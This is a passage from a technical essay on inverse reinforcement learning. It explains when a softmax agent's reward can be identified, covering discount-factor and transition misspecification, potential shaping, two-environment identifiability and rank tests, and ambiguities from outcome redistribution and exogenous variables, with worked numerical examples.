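By the weaker standard, a softmax model based on the values of optimal play is quite robust, because it finds a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. By the stronger standard, it is robust only to a wrong temperature, and the version in which the agent also values its own future randomness is robust only to a wrong weight on that randomness. The assumption of perfect optimality isn't robust to any error by either standard.

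So the softmax model works for an agent that makes many kinds of random mistakes, but not for one whose usual choice is a mistake. The person at the corner near the doughnut shop regularly chooses the option that is worse by their own long-run preferences. A learner that assumes the most frequent action is the best will get this person's reward wrong.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

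Skalse and Abate were surprised by how much the inferred reward depends on the assumed discount factor, which researchers often choose more or less arbitrarily. For example, a maze might have two goals, x and y, where y is worth 0.1 times as much as x and every other square is worth nothing. An agent that discounts at 0.5 goes to x if x is three steps further away than y, because 0.5³ = 0.125, which is more than 0.1, and to y if x is four steps further away, because 0.5⁴ is about 0.06, which is less. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.8 concludes from the same choices that y is worth between 0.8⁴ and 0.8³ times as much as x, or between 0.41 and 0.51.

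Observing the agent more often in these mazes wouldn't correct the error, because the definition of robustness already assumes that the learner knows the policy perfectly. The error arises when the learner converts the policy into a reward. Extra data would only make the learner more certain that the agent switches goals between three steps and four. New mazes with the same two goals at other distances would confirm the wrong value.

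An environment where distance doesn't matter could expose the error. If y and a gamble for x are equally far away, the agent chooses a 20 per cent chance of x over y, a choice the learner's estimate rules out. By adjusting the odds, the learner could find the correct value of 0.1, then return to the mazes and work out that the discount factor is between 0.46 and 0.56. But it has to treat the discount factor as unknown, or it will find, as with the cycle, that no sensible reward fits.

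The general theorem relies on potential shaping. If a shaping term built with a discount factor of 0.5 is added to the reward of an agent that discounts at 0.5, the agent behaves as before, so the learner receives the same policy and infers the same reward. But when policies are evaluated with a discount factor of 0.8, such a term can change which policies are optimal, and the inferred reward must then be wrong for at least one of the original and shaped rewards. The theorem covers any behavioural model whose predicted policy is unchanged by potential shaping, and any environment where actions affect what happens next.

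A similar argument applies to a learner that has the wrong transition rules. Suppose an action leads to x or z, and the learner believes the odds are even when x actually comes up 80 per cent of the time. If rewards can depend on where an action leads, we can add 1 to the reward for arriving at x and subtract 1 from the reward for arriving at z. At the odds the learner believes, the average reward stays the same, so the learner cannot detect the change. At the real odds, the change makes the action worth 0.6 more. Skalse and Abate prove that no model unaffected by such changes is robust to wrong transition rules.

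Restricting the possible rewards can help. If the learner knows that only one transition in the environment has a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so a wrong factor may do no harm. The theorems also require exactly the right optimal policies. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to similar policies, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replaced exact equivalence with a measure of error and concluded that even very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

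Such results show only what can happen, because they concern the rewards and environments where inference goes most wrong. In the mazes of Shah and colleagues, the exact calculation scored 96 when it assumed the wrong kind of discounting, because it only had to locate the most valuable square, and a hyperbolic discounter usually ends up there too. The same calculation scored below 9 for an optimal agent with added noise. Both models were wrong about one feature of the agent, and the learner could not have determined from behaviour alone which error would do less harm.

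## Noisily optimal agents: how two environments can be enough

If the learner does know how the agent chooses, a noisily optimal agent's action probabilities give equations for the reward, while an optimal agent's choices give only inequalities. Cao and colleagues used such equations to show that two environments are typically enough to find the whole reward, up to a constant. Amin and Singh's tournaments and gambles took 14 environments for 100 states, and gave the reward only to within 0.01. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer method requires the learner to know the probability of every action in every state, and to know that the agent follows the softmax rule exactly, at a known temperature.

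### One free number per state

The softmax rule starts from the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)].

With temperature λ, the agent takes each action with probability

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to it. The value of a state, counting the value the agent places on randomness, is V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ). When λ is close to 0 the agent nearly always takes the best action, and when λ is very large it chooses almost evenly.

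Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The probabilities therefore show how the actions in a state compare, but not how much of an action's appeal is immediate reward and how much is the prospect of a better place. Solving for the reward makes the gap in the learner's knowledge visible:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The learner knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing V with any function v of the state gives a reward that produces exactly the observed policy and has v as its value function. They also prove that every reward that produces this policy can be written this way.

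To prove this, we compute Q(s, a) from v with the reward defined in this way, which gives λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the formula for the value of a state gives v(s) + λ log Σ_b π(b|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function, and the softmax rule then returns π.

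Counting unknowns and constraints gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The k action probabilities in each state sum to one, so only k − 1 of them are independent, and the learner has n(k − 1) constraints in total. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state, which is why the feasible set for a noisily optimal agent in the three-place world had three dimensions.

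A world with only two places, x and y, illustrates the ambiguity. At each step the agent can stay or switch. It receives a reward of 1 at x and 0 at y, whichever action it takes. Its temperature is 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Being at x is worth exactly 1 more than being at y, because the agent can reach the same two places from either one and only the current reward differs. An action that leads to x is therefore worth 0.9 more than one that leads to y, and the agent takes it with odds of e^0.9 to 1. This means the agent chooses to stay when at x, and to switch when at y, 71 per cent of the time.

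Suppose the learner knows these percentages exactly. Raising v by the same amount in both places only adds a constant to the reward, so the ambiguity that matters is in the gap v(x) − v(y). The three candidates in the table all reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly. The last column shows what each predicts if the agent's discount factor falls to 0.5.

| Candidate reward | Stay at x | Leave x | Stay at y | Leave y | Predicted stays at x when γ = 0.5 |
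| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward (gap of 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| Logarithmic reward (gap of 0) | −0.34 | −1.24 | −1.24 | −0.34 | 71% |
| Staying pays nothing (gap of −9) | 0 | −9 | 0 | 9 | 99% |

In the last row, the agent gets a reward of −9 for leaving x and +9 for coming back. A patient agent is only slightly reluctant to leave, because the reward for coming back is worth 8.1 to it, while an impatient agent hardly ever leaves.

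### How economists fix the free numbers

Econometricians worked on this problem well before machine learning researchers did. John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines of a fleet of buses, used the softmax model. In 2002 Magnac and Thesmar showed, in Kang's restatement, that two rewards lead to the same choice probabilities in one environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the states each action can lead to. Shaping is therefore the only ambiguity for a softmax agent, whereas a perfectly optimal agent's reward is ambiguous in other ways too.

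The economists' usual remedy is to name one action in each state, the anchor, and to declare its reward known, often zero. In Kang's account of the bus model the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost belongs to the specification of the model. Once the anchor's reward is zero, the value of each state must satisfy

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(anchor|s),

where s′ is the state that the anchor action leads to and the temperature is 1. This is one linear equation per state, and together the equations have a single solution. The learner then compares each action's probability with the anchor's to find its Q, and subtracts the discounted future value to find its reward.

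In the world with two places, we use staying as the anchor. The agent stays at x with probability 0.71, whose logarithm is −0.34, so V(x) = 0.9V(x) + 0.34 and V(x) is about 3.4. The same steps give a V(y) of about 12.4. The difference V(x) − V(y) is therefore about −9, and the last row of the table shows the resulting reward.

Kang stresses that the anchor is "a normalization, not a restriction", since it fits any softmax policy. It is also harmless for many purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that all the rewards that fit the behaviour agree on how much better one policy is than another, as long as the transition rules and discount factor stay the same. But the agent's true reward may not satisfy the normalisation, and then predictions about a changed environment can be badly wrong. At the lower discount factor, the agent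 in the example would stay at x 62 per cent of the time, but the economist who had set the reward of staying to zero would predict 99 per cent. An anchor helps with such predictions only if someone knows its reward from another source, such as an invoice for a bus engine.

### Solving for the values with a second environment

A second environment can take the place of that outside knowledge. Suppose the learner observes the agent under new transition rules, a new discount factor, or both, while the reward for each action in each state remains the same. The formula for R must give the same answer both times, so for every state and action

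λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

The subscripts mark the two environments. The values v₁ and v₂ are unknown and may differ, because a state can be a better starting point in one environment than in the other. With n states and k actions, there are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if these equations determine v₁ and v₂ up to a constant.

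In the world with two places, let the second environment have the same paths but a discount factor of 0.5. The agent now stays at x 62 per cent of the time and stays at y 38 per cent of the time. Write d₁ and d₂ for the gap in value between x and y in each environment. The reward for staying at x exceeds the reward for staying at y by 0.9 + 0.1d₁ according to the first set of choices, and by 0.5 + 0.5d₂ according to the second. The reward for leaving x exceeds the reward for staying there by −0.9 + 0.9d₁ according to the first, and by −0.5 + 0.5d₂ according to the second. Setting each pair equal gives

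0.1d₁ − 0.5d₂ = −0.4
0.9d₁ − 0.5d₂ = 0.4.

The only solution is d₁ = d₂ = 1. Staying at x therefore gives 1 more unit of reward than staying at y, and leaving a place gives the same reward as staying there, as in the true reward function.

For general discount factors, the coefficients are 1 − γ₁ and −(1 − γ₂) in one equation and γ₁ and −γ₂ in the other. Two such equations have a single solution when their determinant isn't zero. Here the determinant is γ₁ − γ₂, so any difference between the discount factors is enough if the learner knows the probabilities exactly. With estimated probabilities, the size of the difference matters. If the right-hand sides are each off by up to 0.01, the estimate of d₁ can be off by 0.01 divided by the difference between the discount factors. That is 0.025 for factors of 0.9 and 0.5, but 1 for factors of 0.9 and 0.89, which is as large as the gap itself. Cao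 and colleagues likewise note that the theorem's practical usefulness in the general case depends on how sensitive the solution is to small errors.

Two places and two actions give four equations, but only three are independent, so the learner can use the fourth as a check. In each environment, the learner adds the log odds of switching versus staying at the two places. The total should be the same in both environments, because whatever future value the agent gains by switching one way it loses by switching back. In the example, both totals are zero. If they differed, no reward could explain both sets of choices, and the learner's model of the agent would have to be wrong.

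One way to apply the method is to change the discount factor while keeping the reward fixed. Cao and colleagues describe two agents with the same reward but different discount factors, which is a strong assumption to make about two people. An experimenter can get the same effect with one person by ending the task at random. If the person's discount factor is 0.9 and the task ends after each step with probability 4/9, they should behave as if the factor were 0.5, provided they expect nothing of value after the task ends. The experimenter can instead change where the actions lead, for example by swapping the effects of the two actions, which also works in the world with two places.

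### Checking whether two environments are enough

The condition in Cao and colleagues' theorem is hard to check as they state it, because it concerns every possible pair of value functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, write the two tables I − γ₁P_a and I − γ₂P′_a side by side, where P_a and P′_a hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. Then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations it contains, is

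2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. Full rank would be 2|S|, but no observation can remove the constant. In the world with two places, the rank is 3 if the discount factors differ and 2 if they don't.

Some pairs of environments fail the test. If the same wall divides both mazes in two, the learner can never find out how the rewards on one side compare with those on the other, because the agent never chooses between them. A third environment with a gap in the wall could help, and Rolland and colleagues extend the test to any number of environments. If part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of environments is enough.

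Cao and colleagues tested their result on a problem with ten states, five actions, and randomly generated rewards and transition rules. They first fitted a reward to one policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, from six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the fit consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from numerical errors about a tenth as large as before. They didn't check whether their environments met the condition, so the experiment doesn't show how often it holds in practice.

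Rolland and colleagues checked the rank condition on random problems with 18 states and five actions. The rank was the required 35 for all 100 random seeds. This is only partly reassuring, because each problem has 90 equations for 36 unknowns, and random transition rules have no walls or other regularities that would make some equations redundant. Their maze of 100 squares is closer to a real task, since each move leads only to a neighbouring square. In one environment a randomly chosen neighbour replaced the intended square 40 per cent of the time, and in the other 20 per cent. The condition held when both environments had the same discount factor, and also when they had the same transition rules and differed only in the discount factor. In both cases the researchers recovered the reward up to a constant.

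These tests used exact transition probabilities. A learner that has to estimate them faces the problem that tiny errors can change a matrix's rank, so that a hopeless pair of environments may seem to pass. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safer version. Among the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds in different directions, the second smallest must be greater than

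ε√(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂),

where ε bounds the error in each action's transition table and k is the number of actions. For the two places with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, this tolerates an error of about nine percentage points in every transition probability. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it tolerates about 0.2 points.

### The unit comes from the temperature

The learner in this section can determine the unit of the reward, which Amin and Singh's learner never could, but only because it knows the temperature. Multiplying every reward by ten makes every value ten times as large, so if the temperature is also multiplied by ten, the ratios Q/λ that determine the agent's choices stay the same. In the example, the learner could tell that the reward for x is 1 higher than the reward for y because it knew that the temperature was 1. An agent with a difference of 10 and a temperature of 10 would behave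 the same way in every environment.

Behaviour therefore identifies the reward divided by the temperature. If the learner knows the temperature, it can work out the unit of reward. Otherwise, the unit and a constant remain unknown, as in 2016. Researchers often set the temperature to 1 without measuring it, which amounts to using the agent's noise as the unit of reward.

This choice of unit doesn't affect the signs or rankings of rewards, but it may affect comparisons between people. Suppose a learner assumes that Ann and Ben both have a temperature of 1, infers rewards for each, and then adds them up. If Ann chooses more consistently than Ben, her inferred rewards will be larger, and the learner will give her wishes more weight. She may be more consistent because she cares more than he does, or just because she is less easily distracted.

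We could measure the temperature, at least in money, by offering a known payment for an action, if the person takes the payment at face value. Suppose we add $1 to the reward for one of two actions, without affecting what follows. If this raises the log odds of taking that action by 0.5, the temperature is $2.

The theorem about two environments also assumes that the temperature is the same in both, and a learner may not notice if this is false. Suppose the agent at the lower discount factor is also more erratic, with a temperature of 2. It still values x at 1 and y at 0, but it now stays at x only 56 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 in both environments finds that d₁ is about 1.6 instead of 1. It wrongly concludes that the agent enjoys leaving x 0.56 more than staying there, and dislikes leaving y by the same amount. Checking the leftover equation doesn't reveal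 the error, because the totals are zero at any temperature. If the agent had liked or disliked switching overall, the total would have changed with the temperature, and the learner could have noticed.

### When one environment is enough

The second environment matters because it separates immediate reward from future value. Some tasks allow this separation without a second environment. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kim and colleagues studied softmax agents in tasks with a deadline, where each action has only one possible outcome. They proved necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the reward and gave efficient algorithms for testing whether an environment meets them. Cao and colleagues extended the result to actions with uncertain outcomes.

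As a deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, and on the last step it has none. In the world with two places, suppose the agent makes exactly two decisions, and nothing it does matters after that. At the second decision, it stays half of the time whether it is at x or y, so the learner concludes that staying and leaving give the same reward in each place. At the first decision, the agent stays at x 71 per cent of the time. Since staying gives no more immediate reward than leaving, the agent must be looking forward to being at x on the last step, and the learner can work out from the odds that being there is worth 1 more than being at y. The learner has identified the reward up to a constant from one environment, because the two decisions work like observations at two different discount factors.

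This depends on the reward being the same at every step. If the reward could change as the deadline approached, the learner would again have one free number for each state at each step. The learner also needs many short trajectories instead of one long one, because it has to estimate a separate policy for each number of steps remaining.

The environment must also meet two conditions. There must be a moment when the agent could be in any of the states, and the action sequences open to it must produce as many independent patterns of discounted visits as there are states. When every action has only one possible outcome, both conditions hold if the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state from there, and has a deadline at least one step longer than the longest of those trips. This is why two decisions were enough for two places. If the agent can't stay in its starting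 state, it may need more time. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states and loops of two and three steps, where seven steps are enough.

Someone who spends every morning in one of two cafés and every evening in one of two bars doesn't meet the first condition, because there is never a time when a café and a bar are both possible locations. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to every morning's reward and subtracting 10 from every evening's wouldn't change the person's behavior, because each morning's gain cancels the following evening's discounted loss. The learner can therefore compare the cafés with each other and the bars with each other, but not a café with a bar.

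One environment can also be enough without a deadline, if the learner knows that the reward depends only on the state. In the world with two places, it would know that leaving x gives the same reward as staying there. It could then tell from the agent's odds at x that an action leading to x is worth 0.9 more than one leading to y, and dividing by the discount factor gives a gap of 1 between the two places. Cao and colleagues find the exact condition for this to work in general. When the outcome of every action is certain, the condition is that choices link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent could go to either of them from the same state, which may be one of the two, and links can form chains. The cafés and bars fail again, since the agent never chooses between a café and a bar.

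Rolland and colleagues point out that the general condition is the same as the condition for identifying an unrestricted reward from two discount factors in one environment. The same environments therefore work whether the learner assumes that the reward doesn't depend on actions or observes the agent under a second discount factor.

The assumption is partly testable, because most policies don't fit any reward of this kind. In the two-place example, the odds of staying at x must equal the odds of leaving y. If the agent stayed at x 71 per cent of the time but left y only 60 per cent of the time, its reward would have to depend on what it does. An agent can still pass the test when the assumption is false. The agent whose rewards are in the last row of the table passes at a discount factor of 0.9, although it cares only about switching.

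### Larger problems and estimated rewards

Real problems rarely have a short list of states. A robot arm's positions and speeds vary continuously, so there is no matrix whose rank one could compute. Cao and colleagues expected most of their results to carry over to such problems with some technical care, and worked out one example, a noisy version of Kalman's problem with a single state variable. In that case, observing one policy leaves two numbers undetermined, apart from the constant, and observing a second agent with a different discount factor determines both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the general results on identifiability to very broad classes of state and action spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

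A learner with records from only one environment still has to choose a normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lets the researcher fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state, with weights of their choice. Putting all the weight on one action gives the economists' anchor, while equal weights fix the average reward. The method, GenPQR, first estimates the agent's action probabilities with any standard classifier. It then solves a linear equation for the values by repeated regression, as in the calculation with the anchor, and computes the reward from them.

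The paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns mainly from the occasions when the agent took the anchor action. In simulations with 40 actions, those occasions were scarce, and DeepPQR's mean squared error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The anchor's true reward was zero in these simulations, so the results show how accurately each method estimates a reward when the normalisation is correct, but not whether an analyst can find a correct one.

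Another experiment in the paper estimates the normalisation from data. The learner received 2,500 trajectories of behaviour without rewards, and a separate sample of states and noisy rewards without actions. Averaging the recorded rewards in each state gives the one number per state that behaviour does not determine. With 5,000 trajectories in the additional sample, the mean squared error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor and 2.25 for DeepPQR. A hospital with records of how patients fared under standard care might be able to do something similar. The missing numbers would then come from measured outcomes, and the learner would have to assume that those outcomes are what the physicians were trying to achieve.

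All of these methods work less well as the agent gets closer to optimal, because they use the logarithm of each action's probability, which magnifies errors in small probabilities. After 1,000 visits to a state, the standard error of the logarithm is about 0.03 for an action that the agent takes half of the time, and about 1 for an action that it takes once in a thousand visits. The paper's error bound grows as the rarest action becomes rarer. At a temperature of zero, the agent never takes the inferior actions, so the learner again has only inequalities.

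## How the boundary moves with what the reward may depend on

The theorem that two environments can be enough to identify the reward applies when the reward depends only on the state and the action. If the reward may also depend on the next state, a second environment no longer resolves some of the ambiguity it otherwise would, and new ambiguities appear. Skalse and Abate point out that Ng and Russell, who defined rewards on states, and Cao and colleagues, who defined them on states and actions, missed part of the ambiguity.

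### Groups of rewards that fit the same evidence

Skalse and colleagues treat any source of evidence as a function f from reward functions to data, such as the agent's policy in a particular environment. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), a learner can't distinguish R₁ from R₂, even with unlimited data. Reward functions therefore fall into groups that produce the same data, and the learner can only find out which group contains the true one.

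A use of the reward is also a function, g, such as one that maps a reward to the best policy for a certain task. This use tolerates the ambiguity if g gives the same result for all rewards in the same group, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the world with three places, rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0 for x, y and z belong to the same group as rewards of 1, 0 and 0.4, because an optimal agent goes to x under both. Either reward is enough to find the best policy in that environment. To rank all the policies, the learner has to know which reward is correct, because staying at y is better than staying at z under the first and worse under the second. The ranking matters if the learner's planning method may return a policy other than the best one.

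Skalse's (2025) doctoral thesis, also called *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows by counting that optimal behaviour almost never determines the ranking of policies. In a world with three places and three actions in each, the optimal actions in each place can form seven different sets, which gives 7³ = 343 patterns, but there are infinitely many ways to rank the policies. A noisily optimal agent's action probabilities do determine the ranking in the environment where the learner observes them.

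Each new environment divides the rewards into groups whose members the learner cannot tell apart in that environment. If two environments each separate some rewards that the other leaves together, the learner gets strictly more information from both than from either alone. An ambiguity is experimental if some further environment would split the group that remains, and representational if none would.

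### What optimal and noisy behaviour leave open

For an optimal agent that takes each of its optimal actions with some probability, Skalse and colleagues describe the groups exactly. R₂ is in the same group as R₁ if there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

where the two sides are equal for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Ψ is then the value function of R₂. To construct a member of the group, one can choose any Ψ, give the optimal actions whatever rewards make the two sides equal, and give every other action less. If Ψ is zero everywhere in the three-place world, going to x or staying there pays 0, and any other step has a cost. The cost could be 1 for one step and 1,000 for another.

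If the learner sees only trajectories, the rewards in places the agent never visits can vary even more. They still have an upper limit, because a large enough reward at an unvisited place z would have drawn the agent there.

We can infer how much worse each inferior action is from the odds that a noisily optimal agent takes it. For this agent, two rewards are in the same group exactly when potential shaping and next-state redistribution can turn one into the other. Potential shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the softmax probabilities don't change. Next-state redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. If the reward can't depend on the next state, redistribution is impossible and shaping is the only ambiguity left.

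### Shaping when the paths change

When rewards depend only on states and any state can follow any other, shaping can only shift the reward by a constant. Rewards that depend on both states and actions allow other kinds of shaping. Suppose each place in the two-place world has a door A that leads back to the same place and a door B that leads to the other. The true reward is still 1 at x and 0 at y, whichever door the agent takes. Shaping with a potential of 10 at x and 0 at y and a discount factor of 0.9 turns this reward into one of the misleading candidates from the previous section: 0 for door A in either place, −9 for door B at x and 9 for door B at y. A noisily optimal agent with either reward stays at x 71 per cent of the time.

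If the doors are swapped, so that B leads back to the same place and A leads to the other one, the agent with the true reward still prefers to be at x and takes door B there 71 per cent of the time. The agent with the shaped reward still loses 9 for using door B at x and gains 9 for using it at y. It will therefore leave x through door A almost every time and stay at y by using door B repeatedly, which would make the two agents easy to tell apart by their behaviour.

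In general, suppose someone adds shaping that the learner can't detect under transition rules P₁. If the reward can't depend on the next state, the added amount is its average,

γΣP₁(s′|s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

and this amount stays with the state and action when the rules change to P₂. Under the new rules, it equals a proper shaping term plus

γΣ[P₁(s′|s, a) − P₂(s′|s, a)]Φ(s′).

This leftover is the discounted change in the expected potential of the next state. The learner can detect it unless it is also a shaping term under the new rules, with a different potential. The rank test of Rolland and colleagues checks for this exception.

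If the reward may instead depend on transitions, neither the swap nor any other change in the transition rules can expose shaping, because the shaping terms still cancel along any trajectory. For example, an agent that loses 9 for moving from x to y and gains 9 for moving back does so whichever door it uses.

So what a learner can infer from a second environment depends on the assumption that the reward stays with the door. Suppose this assumption is false, and the agent cares only about moving between x and y, with the rewards of −9 and 9. A learner that assumes door rewards and watches the agent before and after the swap will find that, up to a constant, only a reward of 1 at x and 0 at y fits. This reward is wrong, even though it fits both environments perfectly. At a discount factor of 0.5, the learner would predict that the agent stays at x 62 per cent of the time, when it would actually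 stay 99 per cent. Seeing the agent at that discount factor would at least show the learner that no door reward fits all three observations.

### Shaping when the discount factor changes

This last observation helps because the terms in a shaping reward cancel at only one discount factor. If the shaping uses γ₁ and the agent discounts at γ₂, we can split the added reward into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

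The part in brackets is shaping for an agent that discounts at γ₂, so it has no effect on behaviour. The remaining term, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), acts as an ordinary reward for arriving at s′. In the example, the potential of x is 10, so changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves an extra reward of (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 for every arrival at x. The agent's odds of staying there rise from e^0.5:1 to e^4.5:1, so the probability of staying rises from 62 to 99 per cent.

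Skalse uses the same calculation in his thesis to find out when a change in the discount factor exposes shaping. Give a single state s a potential of X and every other state a potential of 0. For an agent that discounts at γ₂, the shaping then changes the value of a policy by

(γ₁ − γ₂)Xn − Xp,

where n is the expected number of arrivals at s, with later arrivals discounted, and p is the probability of starting there. The policy affects n but not p. If the agent can influence how often it arrives at s, the shaping therefore favours some policies over others. Only in a world where actions make no difference to where the agent goes would every such term stay hidden.

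The two discount factors can be close together, as long as the learner knows the policy exactly. Suppose entering s adds 900 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.9 these cancel, but at 0.89 a detour through s gains 10. If the potential at s were 10 instead of 1,000, the gain would be only 0.1, which a learner with limited data could easily miss.

An experimenter can end the task at random instead of lowering the discount factor, but this needs more care when rewards depend on transitions. Under shaping, the end counts as a state with a potential of 0, so an agent whose task ends at x would lose 10 on the final step. This loss cancels what the agent gained by arriving at x, so the learner can't detect the shaping. The experiment therefore works only if the learner knows that the agent gets no reward or penalty for the ending itself.

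### Redistribution between the outcomes of a gamble

Shaping moves reward between one step and the next, while redistribution moves it between the possible outcomes of a single step. Suppose a gamble leads to x or z with equal probability. One agent receives 3 for reaching x and −1 for reaching z, and another receives 1 either way. Both receive 1 on average, so if they maximise expected reward, they behave identically. If the probability of x rises to three quarters, the first agent receives 2 on average and the second still receives 1, so their choices may differ.

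The difference can be large. In an example adapted from Skalse's thesis, a robot moves on a slippery grid that has no edges. When it tries to go right, it moves one column to the right and, with equal probability, stays in the same row or shifts up or down one row. Moves in the other directions are slippery in the same way. One reward function gives the robot 1 for any step to the right and −1 for any step to the left. Another gives it 5 for a step up and to the right, and −1 for a step straight right or down and to the right. The mirror-image steps to the left get the opposite amounts. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average reward of 1 under both functions, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. On a dry floor, where the robot always moves as intended, going right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

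Drying the floor would distinguish these two rewards, but such a change doesn't remove all redistribution. For a given state and action, the rewards for the possible outcomes affect the agent's choices only through their probability-weighted average. Each environment therefore provides at most one equation for these rewards. If an action has three possible outcomes, two environments provide at most two equations for three unknowns.

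For example, suppose a gamble leads to x, y or z with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in one environment and 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in another. We can add 1 to the rewards for arriving at x and y, and subtract 3 from the reward for arriving at z. The average change is 1/2 + 1/4 − 3/4 = 0 in the first environment and 1/4 + 1/2 − 3/4 = 0 in the second, so the agent behaves as before in both. In a third environment, where z has probability 1/2 and x and y have 1/4 each, the same change lowers the average reward by 1.

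With m possible outcomes, two environments always leave at least m − 2 degrees of freedom in the reward for each state and action. Even with two outcomes, two environments may not be enough, because the agent's behaviour reveals the average reward over outcomes in each environment only up to a shaping term, which can differ between the environments.

Counting equations gives a minimum number of environments the learner needs. If each of three actions in the three-place world can lead to any of the three places, there are 27 rewards to find. Shaping hides three numbers if the discount factor stays the same across environments, which leaves 24. A noisily optimal agent reveals two independent odds in each place, or six numbers per environment, so the learner needs at least four environments, compared with two for rewards on states and actions. With 100 states and four actions that can each lead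 anywhere, it needs at least 133. If those 100 states are squares in a maze and each move can only end in one of four neighbouring squares, the minimum falls to five.

Changing the discount factor doesn't help with redistribution, because it leaves each action's average reward unchanged. To recover a reward on transitions, the learner needs a change in the transition probabilities to deal with redistribution and a change in the discount factor to deal with shaping.

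Skalse and colleagues also consider agents whose rewards are themselves random, and changing the transition rules can't affect this randomness. For example, a machine at x might pay the agent 0 or 2 with equal probability each time, or it might always pay 1. Both have the same average wherever the agent's actions lead, so the agent's choices can't distinguish them. If the experimenter can change how often the machine pays out, the payout becomes an outcome with adjustable odds, and the ambiguity is experimental again.

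### Rewards for things the agent cannot affect

An exogenous variable is part of the state, such as the weather, that changes regardless of what the agent does. It may affect everything else, for instance by making some paths slippery. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, no number of environments identifies the reward up to a constant, even if the variable behaves differently in each.

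To see why, give the agent an additional reward g(w) that depends only on the weather w. Let G(w) be the discounted total that the agent can expect from this reward if today's weather is w. Then

G(w) = g(w) + γE[G(w′)],

where w′ is tomorrow's weather. No action appears in this equation, so the total is the same whatever the agent does. If a sunny day is worth 1, a rainy day 0, each day has an 80 per cent chance of being like the one before, and γ is 0.9, the agent can expect about 6.1 from the weather on a sunny day and 3.9 on a rainy one. In a climate where every day is equally likely to be sunny or rainy, these totals become 5.5 and 4.5. The agent gets them whether it goes to a café, goes to the park or stays in bed, so it makes the same choices as an agent that doesn't care about the weather.

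The reward for the weather is a form of shaping with potential −G(w). When the climate or the discount factor changes, the potential that hides the reward also changes, so the leftover is itself a shaping term. The rank test checks for this coincidence, which occurs in every environment with exogenous variables.

The learner can still find out a lot about how the weather affects the agent's preferences. It may discover that the agent slightly prefers the park to the café when it's sunny and strongly prefers the café when it rains. But it can't find out whether the agent would rather have a sunny day at the park or a rainy day in the café, because the agent never gets to choose between the two.

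Rolland and colleagues tested this in a maze of 100 squares where a wind from one of four directions pushes the agent an extra step. Observing agents under more wind distributions reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth agent. Additional agents made no difference, and some ambiguity remained. They suspect that the number of agents needed depends on the number of possible wind directions.

Restricting what the reward may depend on can remove this ambiguity without any new observations. Rolland and colleagues also studied a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model had 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, and the two environments differed in how much productivity fluctuated. The learner's equations left 248 numbers undetermined, when the fewest possible was one. A separate constant for each level of productivity accounts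 for 20 of them. Many of the others may have remained undetermined because the firm's capital followed the same rule in both environments.

The researchers then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three quantities: the firm's sales, its existing capital and its investment. Under this assumption, the same two environments determined all three weights exactly. They also determined the reward's zero point, because no combination of the three quantities is constant. But the assumption also rules out an owner who simply enjoys running a productive firm. Someone who already knows that owners care only about these quantities can use this method safely, but nobody can confirm that from the firm's behaviour.

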